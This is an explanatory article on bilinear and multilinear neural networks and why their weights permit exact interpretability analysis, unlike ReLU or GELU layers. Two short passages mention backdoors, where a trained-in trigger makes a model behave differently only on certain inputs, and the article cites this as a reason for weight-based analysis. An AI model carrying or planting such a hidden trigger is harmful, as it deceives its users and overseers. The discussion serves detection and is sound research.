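# Multilinear neural networks and why they can be analysed exactly from their weights

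## Layers, weights and products

A multilinear neural network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is multiplication. Most networks alternate linear steps, which scale numbers and add them up, with a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A multilinear network instead computes several linear functions of its input and multiplies the results. Each output is therefore a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients can be calculated from the network's weights by arithmetic.

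Interest in these networks comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, part by part, what a trained network computes. Researchers mostly study ordinary networks experimentally, by running them on many inputs and looking for patterns in what happens inside. For a multilinear network, they can do much of this work with algebra on the weights, without running the network.

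### What an ordinary layer computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, the vector x, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. The weights are numbers, usually arranged in matrices, that change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

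The standard layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In its simplest form it consists of two matrices with a function φ between them:

MLP(x) = D φ(Lx)

Each row of L produces one weighted sum of the inputs, the value of one neuron or hidden unit. The function φ then changes each of those values, and D mixes the results into the output. Two common choices for φ are

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z Φ(z)

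where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. ReLU turns −1 into 0 and leaves 1 alone; GELU turns them into roughly −0.16 and 0.84. Both are element-wise nonlinearities, meaning that the same function acts on each neuron's value without regard to the others. Without φ the two matrices would merge into one, DL, and the layer could do nothing but scale and add. With φ it can compute far more, though its output is no longer a polynomial with coefficients that anyone could write down.

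Large language models use the transformer architecture, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternates MLP layers with attention layers. Attention passes information between positions in the sequence, in amounts that the network computes from the text. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in such models (Sharkey, 2023, *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*), so a method that cannot handle them leaves out most of the network.

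### From a gate to a product

Many recent transformers use a gated version of the MLP. The original gated linear unit, or GLU, computes two linear functions of the same input, passes one of them through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the two entry by entry. Since the sigmoid squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1, the first factor works as a gate on the second: near 0 it blocks the signal and near 1 it lets the signal through. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. The one that caught on is SwiGLU, which uses Swish(z) = z σ(z). Leaving out biases, and writing ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the layer is

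SwiGLU(x) = D(Swish(Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Delete Swish and what remains is the bilinear layer:

Bilinear(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Some authors give the name to the product alone and treat D as a separate step, which makes no difference to the mathematics.

The smallest useful example has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Take L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1. Then Lx = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = x₁ and Rx = 0·x₁ + 1·x₂ = x₂, and the output is x₁x₂. With the same weights, the three kinds of layer give these values:

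| Layer | Output | At x = (3, 2) | At x = (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | σ(x₁)·x₂ | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| SwiGLU | x₁σ(x₁)·x₂ | 5.72 | −0.28 |
| Bilinear | x₁x₂ | 6 | −6 |

SwiGLU is close to a plain product when the first factor is large and positive. When that factor is negative, the gate in SwiGLU nearly shuts, while the product in a bilinear layer changes sign. The word "gate" therefore fits a bilinear layer badly, because both factors are unbounded and play the same role.

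Gated and bilinear layers have three matrices, while the plain MLP has two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units in the three-matrix layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. His model's vectors have 768 entries, so both versions have 4,718,592 weights per layer. With equal numbers of weights, the bilinear layer predicted missing text better than the ReLU and GELU versions and slightly worse than SwiGLU.

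### Linear in each copy, nonlinear in the input

The function x₁x₂ is not linear in x, even though "bilinear" means linear in each of two arguments. A linear function's value at u + v is the sum of its values at u and at v, but the example layer gives 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), and 1 at their sum, (1, 1). Doubling the input to a linear function also doubles its output, but doubling the layer's input from (3, 2) to (6, 4) quadruples its output from 6 to 24.

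The puzzle goes away once the two places where x enters the formula have separate names. Let

B(u, v) = D((Lu) ⊙ (Rv))

Hold v still, and B is linear in u; hold u still, and it is linear in v. In the example B(u, v) = u₁v₂, and doubling u alone doubles the result. The layer evaluates B(x, x), with the same vector in both places, so nobody can double one copy and leave the other as it was. Both double, hence the factor of four. The missing 1 turns up in the same way. Write e₁ for (1, 0) and e₂ for (0, 1) and expand:

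B(e₁ + e₂, e₁ + e₂) = B(e₁, e₁) + B(e₁, e₂) + B(e₂, e₁) + B(e₂, e₂) = 0 + 1 + 0 + 0

The nonlinearity comes entirely from the cross terms, which are products of one input with another, and each cross term has its own coefficient. A function is multilinear if it is linear in each of its arguments when the others are held fixed. A bilinear function is a multilinear function of two arguments.

### Tensors and contraction

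A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and its order is the number of indices. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. A tensor of order three is a block of numbers with height, width and depth.

Contraction multiplies two tensors and sums over an index they share. Matrix multiplication, Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢₖ Nₖⱼ, is a contraction over k, which appears in both factors but does not appear in the result. Each contraction over one shared index removes two indices, one from each tensor. Contracting a tensor of order three with a vector leaves 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 indices, so the result is a matrix, and contracting that matrix with a second vector leaves a vector.

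This is enough to write a bilinear layer as a single object. Hidden unit h has the value (Σⱼ Lₕⱼ xⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖ xₖ). Multiplying out the brackets and applying D gives, for output number i,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ, where Aᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ

The array A is the layer's weight tensor. It has one index for the output and one for each copy of the input, and it contains every coefficient of the polynomial. In the small example, the only nonzero entry is A₁₁₂ = 1, so the first output is x₁x₂. The central point of Sharkey's note is that a layer that is nonlinear in x can be written as a fixed tensor contracted twice with x, and that contraction is a linear operation.

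In practice there is seldom a reason to write A out in full. For a layer of the size Shazeer trained, A would have 768 × 768 × 768 entries, about 453 million, while the three matrices that determine it have 4.7 million in total.

### Biases and the lifted input

Real layers often add a constant, or bias, to each weighted sum, so that a hidden unit computes (l·x + b)(r·x + c), with l and r the unit's rows of L and R. Multiplied out, this is

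(l·x)(r·x) + c(l·x) + b(r·x) + bc

which has linear terms and a constant besides the products of pairs. The formula for A has no room for those. The remedy is to put a 1 in front of the input and work with the lifted input x̃ = (1, x). The bias b becomes an extra first entry in the row l, and c in the row r, so the unit once again computes a plain product of two linear functions, now of x̃. A linear term is then a product in which one of the factors happens to be the constant 1. With two inputs, the rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) give x₁ · 1 = x₁, and a hidden unit with both rows equal to (1, 0, 0) produces the constant 1, from which D can build a bias on the output.

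*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a multilinear model as one weight tensor contracted with n copies of the lifted input x̃. Its outputs are polynomials of degree at most n, meaning that no term contains more than n input factors. A bilinear layer has n = 2. Feeding one multilinear layer into another gives a multilinear network of higher degree, because a polynomial of polynomials is also a polynomial.

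### Linear, polynomial and tensor networks

A linear network, or deep linear network, is a stack of matrices with no other operations between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, however many are stacked. Theorists use linear networks to study how training proceeds, but they can represent far fewer functions than multilinear networks, which can represent products.

"Polynomial network" is nearly a synonym for "multilinear network", and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable. "Polynomial" describes the function the network computes, and "multilinear" describes the tensor that defines it. In algebra, a "multilinear polynomial" never contains a squared variable, but a multilinear network's output can. For example, setting L and R both to (1, 0) gives x₁².

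A tensor network stores one large tensor as a set of small ones joined by contractions. The matrices L, R and D store the weight tensor A in this way. The term came from quantum physics, and in machine learning it often refers to compression. An engineer takes a weight matrix from an ordinary model, reshapes it into an array of higher order and stores that array as a chain of small tensors. The layer remains linear, and *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) describes it as a sparse, structured deep linear network. Any ReLU beside the layer also remains, so a model can store every layer as a tensor network and still not be multilinear. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, instead uses "tensor network" for the multilinear models themselves.

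### Reading weights and reading activations

Most interpretability researchers start from a network's activations rather than its weights. They run the model on a large body of text or images, record its activations and search them for structure, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express the activations as sums of a few directions, called features. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that this approach shows which features are present but not how the layer formed them or what effect they have later in the network.

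Another limit of studying activations is that the findings cover only the inputs someone ran. For example, an attacker might train a backdoor into a model, so that it responds in a certain way only when the input contains a trigger. Activations from a dataset without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite backdoors as a reason to want measures that depend on the model alone. The weights are the same for every input, so a formula derived exactly from them holds for every input, including triggers no one has thought to try. It can still be hard to use, because the trigger's effect has to be found among a great many coefficients.

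The weights of a ReLU network are also fixed and fully determine its behaviour, but the element-wise nonlinearity leaves no manageable way to derive that behaviour from the weights.

Weights do not record which inputs actually occur. Sharkey noted that the largest directions in a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights, and he suggested using data to help choose which directions to study. Pearce and colleagues similarly combine data and weights in their work on language models. They take input and output features from dictionaries fitted to activations, then use the weights to find how the layer connects them.

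### A short history

Networks with multiplicative layers are older than transformers. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in 2016 and suggested dropping its sigmoid, which leaves a bilinear layer. Shazeer traced the bilinear layer to their work and, before that, to Mnih and Hinton's 2007 work on language modelling. A separate line of theory, including 2015 work by Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, used tensor decompositions to study which functions deep networks can express. Shazeer's aim was accuracy, and he attributed the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence" rather than explaining it.

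In 2023 Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed using bilinear layers to aid interpretability. Two years earlier, Elhage and colleagues had published a mathematical framework for transformers that contained only attention layers, because they had no way to write an MLP in linear terms. Sharkey showed that a bilinear MLP fits into this framework and wrote out the full expression for a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer. He left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". The expression kept standard attention, which is not polynomial, so the model as a whole was not yet multilinear. The note contained no experiments, and Sharkey wrote that it was an empirical question whether the algebra would reveal anything intelligible in a trained network.

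Pearce, Sharkey and colleagues took up that question in 2024 with trained image classifiers and small language models. Dooms, Gauderis and others extended the method to stacks of layers in 2025. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) builds on the same two papers and proposes a new gate function, intended to match SwiGLU's accuracy while keeping the weight structure that makes bilinear layers readable. In 2026, Riggs trained transformers of about 500 million parameters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced a method for comparing two networks, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* applied bilinear layers to the task that sparse autoencoders usually perform.

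The same few names recur on these papers. Dooms and Riggs share senior authorship of the comparison method, and Dooms was also a lead author with Pearce. In a comment under his post, Riggs guessed that four or five people were working on the approach full time. Much of the evidence for multilinear networks as an interpretability tool therefore comes from close collaborators, and outsiders have had little time to check it.

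*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, August 2026) gives an outside view of the field's size. The survey covers tensor methods at seven stages in the life of a language model, from splitting text into tokens to interpreting the finished system. Tarasov and colleagues judge interpretability the least developed stage after tokenization and count three substantive works in it. One is the paper by Pearce and colleagues, the only one of the three that builds the model itself out of products. Of the other two, PolySAE adds products to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, and TensorLens rewrites an entire standard transformer as one tensor that changes with the input. The count is strict, since it omits the comparison method that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues had published in May.

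## Why ReLU and GELU block exact analysis and products do not

ReLU, GELU and bilinear layers differ only in the step between the first weighted sums and the matrix D. That step determines how much a researcher can learn about the layer from its weights alone.

### ReLU and its regions

When a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the effect of raising x₁ by 1 depends on the starting inputs. At (2, 1), the output rises from 3 to 4. At (−5, 1), the sum is negative both before and after, so the output stays at 0. At (−1.5, 1), the sum moves from −0.5 to 0.5, so the output rises by 0.5. The weight on x₁ is 1 in all three cases, but its effect depends on which side of zero the sum falls, and therefore on x₂, or on the other 767 inputs in a layer with 768.

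Sharkey wrote a ReLU layer's hidden values as m(x) ⊙ (Lx), where m(x) has a 1 for every neuron whose sum is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. All of the layer's nonlinearity is in m(x), and the only general way to find m(x) is to run the input through the layer and see which sums are positive. He called this circular because it assumes the nonlinear computation it is meant to explain. A bilinear layer instead multiplies Rx by Lx, a linear function whose coefficients are the weights.

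Once m is fixed, the ReLU layer is the matrix D diag(m) L, where diag(m) has the entries of m on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All inputs that switch on the same neurons share this matrix and together form a linear region. The neuron above has two regions, one where it computes x₁ + x₂ and one where it computes 0.

With more neurons the regions multiply. Each neuron with two inputs draws a line across the plane, along which its weighted sum is zero. The first line makes two regions out of one. A second line crosses the first, which cuts it into two pieces, and each piece splits a region, so the count goes up by two. The third line adds three and the fourth adds four:

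1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11

Four neurons have 16 combinations of on and off, so at least five of them never occur. Reaching 11 requires that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Without biases, all four lines pass through the origin and make only 8 regions. For m neurons and n inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum, which follows from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky:

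C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of m. For a ReLU layer of the size Shazeer trained, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the maximum number of regions has 749 digits. A single layer with random weights and biases almost always reaches the maximum.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes how each layer can cut up the regions made by earlier layers, so depth can make exact analysis harder. For example, the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) uses two neurons, and it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes only 20 neurons, but the resulting graph rises and falls 512 times over that interval and has 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 neurons could make at most 21 pieces.

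Such constructions are extreme, though. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves upper bounds, independent of depth, on the average number of regions in a network with random initial weights. A deep network can therefore have far fewer regions than the maximum, but even a single wide layer has too many to go through one at a time.

Even counting the regions without listing them can be hard, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can quickly tell whether there is more than one region, but an exact count is #P-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can tell in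 reasonable time, for every such network, whether it is nonlinear at all. For two bilinear layers, one can answer the same question with fairly little computation by expanding the polynomial, which has degree at most four, and checking whether any term above degree one has a nonzero coefficient.

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "region" in the literature. The definitions differ, for example, on whether two neighbouring areas with the same linear function count as one region or two. One of their example networks, with six neurons, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

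### GELU and its endless series

GELU has no corners, so the idea of regions doesn't apply. It can also be written as a sum of powers:

GELU(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + x⁶/(40√(2π)) − …

This follows from the definition GELU(x) = xΦ(x), by expanding Φ around zero and multiplying each term by x. At first sight it looks like good news, since the first two terms make a quadratic polynomial of the kind a bilinear layer computes. The trouble is that the series never ends, and cutting it short works only near zero:

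| Terms kept | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to x² | 0.899 | 5.09 |
| Up to x⁴ | 0.832 | −0.30 |
| Up to x⁶ | 0.842 | 6.98 |
| Up to x⁸ | 0.841 | −0.81 |
| Exact GELU | 0.841 | 3.00 |

Four powers of x are enough at x = 1, but at x = 3 the partial sums alternately overshoot and undershoot the correct value and need many more terms to settle.

In a network, x is a weighted sum of many inputs, so each power mixes them. The square produces products of two inputs, and the fourth power produces products of four. Pearce and colleagues cite these higher-order interactions as one reason that computations through an ordinary MLP are hard to trace. With 768 inputs, there are about 14.6 billion products of degree four alone, and the series continues with the sixth and eighth powers. Swish, the function inside SwiGLU, also has an infinite series, which does not converge when x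 is above π or below −π. ReLU has no such series around zero because it has a corner there.

### Where a product stops

Multiply two weighted sums and there is nothing left over:

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Every term has exactly two input factors, or at most two if the layer has biases. The question that went wrong for ReLU now has a general answer. Using the function B(u, v) = D((Lu) ⊙ (Rv)), with its two inputs kept apart, the effect of adding any vector v to the input x is

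B(x + v, x + v) − B(x, x) = B(x, v) + B(v, x) + B(v, v)

For the layer that computes x₁x₂, raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by x₂. The effect of one input still depends on the other, but the dependence is linear and its coefficients come from the weights. The same formula holds at every input, including (2, 1) and (−5, 1).

Three properties of polynomials make exact analysis possible. The first is that a polynomial has a finite list of coefficients. A quadratic in two inputs has six, one each for the terms 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². With 768 inputs there are 296,065 for each output, which is a lot to read but easy for a computer to store. Two quadratics agree on all inputs exactly when their coefficients are the same.

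A polynomial's values on any small ball of inputs therefore determine its values everywhere, so a polynomial that is zero throughout the ball is zero everywhere. ReLU(x − 1000), by contrast, is zero for every input up to 1,000 and then increases, so no test on smaller inputs could distinguish it from a neuron that always outputs zero. GELU is a convergent power series, so it can't be exactly zero over an interval either, but specifying it takes infinitely many coefficients, and it can be so close to zero that the difference has no practical effect.

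### Adding and composing

Polynomials also remain polynomials when a network adds them or feeds one into another. If two bilinear layers take the same input and the network adds their outputs, the combined weight tensor is the sum of the two tensors. Transformers routinely add layer outputs in the residual stream. Subtraction works too, so the difference between two networks is a network of the same kind, with its own coefficients.

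Composition takes slightly more work. Suppose a first layer produces y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, the second with the help of the constant 1 in the lifted input. If the next layer multiplies them, the result is

y₁y₂ = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂²

and its coefficients again follow from the weights by contraction. The degree can double with each bilinear layer, so the full list soon becomes too long to write out, but researchers can calculate with it while keeping it in factored form.

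ReLU networks also have this closure property, so it can't be the whole explanation. Sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes. But adding two piecewise linear functions requires overlaying their regions and working out a new linear map for each overlap. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have two regions, but their sum has four. By contrast, adding x₁x₂ and x₁² only requires writing down both coefficients.

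### Choosing the axes

The third property is the freedom to change basis, or describe the layer in new coordinates. Researchers want this because the raw coordinates of a network's vectors rarely mean anything, while certain directions, such as sparse autoencoder features, sometimes do.

Part of this freedom exists in every layer. If x = My for an invertible matrix M, then Lx = (LM)y, so L can absorb the change of coordinates, and D can absorb a change on the output side. The obstacle is at the hidden units. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices can pass through a nonlinearity φ, meaning that applying the matrix before φ is equivalent to applying some matrix after it. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number can do this. For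 the sigmoid, only reordering works. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that GELU also allows nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

A general mixing fails because ReLU can discard information needed to compute the output in the new coordinates. For example, take two hidden values, z = (−1, −2), and mix them into their sum and their difference, (−3, 1). ReLU turns the mixed pair into (0, 1) and the original pair into (0, 0), and no matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0, 1).

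One might expect the hidden units of a bilinear layer to mix freely, but they don't. Godfrey and colleagues include powers such as z² in their table, and these pass only reorderings and nonzero rescalings, much like ReLU. The freedom belongs to the weight tensor. In the formula Aᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ, the sum over h removes the hidden units from the description, leaving only indices for inputs and outputs, whose axes anyone can change. If the columns of M are the new input directions and the rows of F are the output directions of interest, the tensor in the new coordinates is

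Ãₐᵦ꜀ = Σᵢⱼₖ Fₐᵢ Aᵢⱼₖ Mⱼᵦ Mₖ꜀

A ReLU layer has no comparable formula, because the sum over neurons can't be carried out before the input is known.

A small case shows what this buys. Let y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Then

x₁x₂ = y₁² − y₂²

One hidden unit can compute the left side, while the right side as written uses two, each squaring its own sum. The two layers have different neurons, but their tensors are identical once x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ count as the same product. In the new coordinates, the output has no cross term, so the two contributions to it are separate. Eigenvectors provide such coordinates for any output of a bilinear layer.

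This freedom leaves researchers without a default place to look, whereas ReLU's rigidity lets them start with individual neurons. Godfrey and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, rotating the axes of a ReLU network's activations left fewer units that matched recognisable concepts. Rotation made no such difference in two networks without a ReLU at that point. The team took this as a possible justification for studying single neurons, but only where the nonlinearity singles them out. With a weight tensor, researchers have to find good directions some other way, and Sharkey conceded that the choice will always be somewhat arbitrary.

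### Exact answers for ReLU networks

Researchers in neural network verification can still prove claims about ordinary networks. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and either proves the claim for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. A typical claim is that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter the label the network gives it.

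ReLU suits this work well, because within each region everything is linear. Suppose the claim is that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Two neurons give four cases:

- With both on, the difference is x₂, which is at most 1.
- With only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂, and since x₁ cannot be positive here, this is again at most 1.
- With only the second on, it is −x₁, which is negative.
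- With both off, it is 0.

That is a complete proof for infinitely many inputs. Real verifiers save effort by showing that many neurons stay on one side of zero for the whole input set, so they don't have to split those neurons into cases.

In the worst case, however, the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and Stargalla and colleagues list it among the problems related to their own proofs. Researchers have nonetheless built several verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams ran theirs on equal-cost hardware, over 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

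Verification is slow and gives limited insight into the network. Each run settles one claim about one set of inputs, and the user has to think of the claim first. For example, a proof that a label is stable does not explain how the network computed that label.

Products do not make all such questions easy, either. Finding the maximum of a quadratic is also NP-hard when each input has its own upper and lower limit. If the inputs instead range over a ball and the layer has no biases, the maximum comes directly from an eigenvalue. Even when every coefficient of a function is known, the difficulty of finding its maximum depends on the shape of the input set.

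### A linear map for one input

Another approach runs the network on an input to get m(x) and then uses it. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each activation function as multiplication by φ(z)/z, the same ratio Sharkey used. For GELU the ratio is Φ(z), so a neuron at z = 1 multiplies its sum by 0.84 and a neuron at z = −1 by 0.16. *TensorLens* also fixes the attention weights and the normalisation scale factors at their values for that input. Every part of the transformer is then linear, and multiplying the parts together gives a single tensor that connects each entry of each input token's vector to each entry of each output vector.

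The tensor reproduces the network's output exactly for the input that produced it, but the ratios change with the input, so each new input needs a new tensor. The tensors are also large. One for 128 tokens with 768 entries each contains about 9.7 billion numbers, and Atad and colleagues used models with at most a billion parameters.

How well does the tensor describe nearby inputs? They prove a bound on the error at X + ε:

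‖T_X‖ ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

where F is the transformer and T_X is its tensor at X. This is a weak guarantee. The second term is the entire change in the network's output, so a forecast of no change at all would have an error no larger than the bound. Nor is the frozen map the best local approximation. When a GELU neuron's sum goes from 1 to 1.1, its output rises by 0.109. The frozen ratio predicts 0.084, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.108.

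The experiments are more encouraging. In one test, Atad and colleagues used the tensor to rank parts of an input by importance, then masked the top-ranked parts first and measured how much the model's final representation changed. On DeiT-Base, an image transformer, the two versions of their method scored 0.82 and 0.66, while every method that combined attention matrices scored below 0.6. Results on models that generate text were less clear.

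They also checked whether the tensors carry over to similar inputs. For relations such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, they averaged the tensors from three examples in the language model Pythia-1B and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, this matched the model's answers more often than an earlier linear method did, but on some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to guessing. The linear description therefore applies to some extent beyond the input it came from, but the extent has to be measured by experiment.

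### Fitting a polynomial to a trained network

One could try to make a trained network easier to interpret by finding the polynomial closest to it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for calculating this polynomial from the network's weights. Which polynomial is closest depends on the distribution of inputs, since a polynomial may fit well for some inputs and badly for others. The paper assumes a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of several, because the required averages can then be calculated directly.

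The idea works on a single neuron. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error from ReLU(z) is approximately

0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z²

The quadratic accounts for 96.7% of the variance in ReLU's output, even though it has no corner, whereas the best straight line accounts for 73%. At z = −6, where ReLU gives 0, the quadratic gives 4.4, but a standard normal variable hardly ever takes values that low, so the error has little effect on the 96.7% figure.

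Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on samples from a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances as the ten digit classes. They did not measure this on the digit images themselves, but they note that people find the samples hard to tell from real ones. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of pixel pairs, so the exact closed-form solution for the mixture would have required a matrix of 95 billion entries. Instead, they calculated the quadratic for standard normal inputs and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

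The approximations captured some of what the original network relied on. Belrose and Rigg found the directions in the image that the linear approximation used most and removed them from the test images. Removing four directions out of 784 brought the original ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing ten reduced it to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

Polynomials above degree two are impractical for wide layers because each extra degree multiplies the number of coefficients by the number of inputs. Belrose and Rigg write that their method can do little by itself where a quadratic fits badly. They tested only networks with one hidden layer, so they did not measure how the errors would build up through a deep network.

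Even a good fit can miss a backdoor, because the 95% is an average over a chosen distribution. A trigger that almost never appears in that distribution adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance.

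## Reading one bilinear layer from its weights

A bilinear layer is already a polynomial, so there is no need to fit one to it. However, a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and no biases has about 227 million distinct coefficients. Pearce and colleagues make these manageable by studying one output at a time. They collect that output's coefficients in a matrix, then rewrite the matrix as a sum of squares.

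### The interaction matrix

We can study any weighted sum of the layer's outputs. The weights form a vector u, called the output direction. If u = (1, 0, 0, …), the sum is the layer's first output. In an image classifier, u might hold the weights that turn the layer's outputs into the score for the digit 3. It can also be the vector for 3 minus the vector for 8, which isolates what makes the classifier score 3 above 8. The matrix for that difference is the matrix for 3 minus the matrix for 8, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinear Decomposition*.

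Subtracting one direction from another can remove patterns a researcher doesn't care about. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, studied what makes a small language model predict the word "swim". At first they mostly found grammatical patterns that would suit any verb, so they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs from the direction for "swim".

Contracting the weight tensor A with u over the output index leaves a matrix:

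Qⱼₖ = Σᵢ uᵢ Aᵢⱼₖ

This is the interaction matrix, and the chosen output equals xᵀQx. Entry Qⱼₖ is the coefficient of the product xⱼxₖ. There is no need to write out A first, because substituting its formula gives

Q = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R

The vector Dᵀu has one entry for each hidden unit, giving that unit's total weight in the chosen output. For a layer of the size Shazeer trained, Q has only 589,824 entries.

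For example, take a layer with a single hidden unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). The unit's rows are l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1). With D = u = 1, the interaction matrix is lrᵀ, whose rows are (1, −1) and (1, −1). Entry by entry, the output is

xᵀQx = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂²

### The antisymmetric part

The two middle terms cancel. Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output, and here the sum is zero. To remove this redundancy in general, split Q into two parts:

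S = ½(Q + Qᵀ) and K = ½(Q − Qᵀ)

The symmetric part S stays the same when its rows and columns trade places. The antisymmetric part K changes sign, so Kᵀ = −K. Since xᵀKx is a single number, it equals its own transpose:

xᵀKx = (xᵀKx)ᵀ = xᵀKᵀx = −xᵀKx

K's contribution equals its own negative, so it is zero at every input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the same argument in terms of indices. Swapping j and k reverses the sign of Kⱼₖ but leaves xⱼxₖ unchanged, so the terms cancel in pairs.

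In the example, S has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and K has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). S gives x₁² − x₂², and K gives −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0. At (3, 2), the symmetric part alone gives 9 − 4 = 5, which equals (3 + 2)(3 − 2).

Two layers compute the same function in direction u exactly when their symmetric parts S are equal, even if their weights differ, because two quadratics agree on all inputs only if their coefficients match. For example, swapping L and R transposes Q but leaves S unchanged. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) train the layer in its usual form and symmetrise the tensor afterwards, which does not change what the layer computes. From here on, Q means the symmetric part.

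### A sum of squares

An eigenvector of Q is a vector v that Q only rescales, so that Qv = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. According to the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix of size d × d has d eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and all its eigenvalues are real. The matrix and the output then take the forms

Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

Here vᵢᵀx measures how far the input extends along vᵢ. Squaring it and multiplying by the eigenvalue gives that eigenvector's contribution to the output. The formula contains no products between different eigenvectors, so the contributions add up.

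Symmetrising the matrix first is essential. The original matrix for (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), has only the eigenvalue 0, although the function is not zero. Its symmetric part has eigenvalues 1 and −1, one for each square in x₁² − x₂².

For the product x₁x₂, the symmetric matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvalues are therefore +½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2:

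x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| Input | Term with λ = +½ | Term with λ = −½ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

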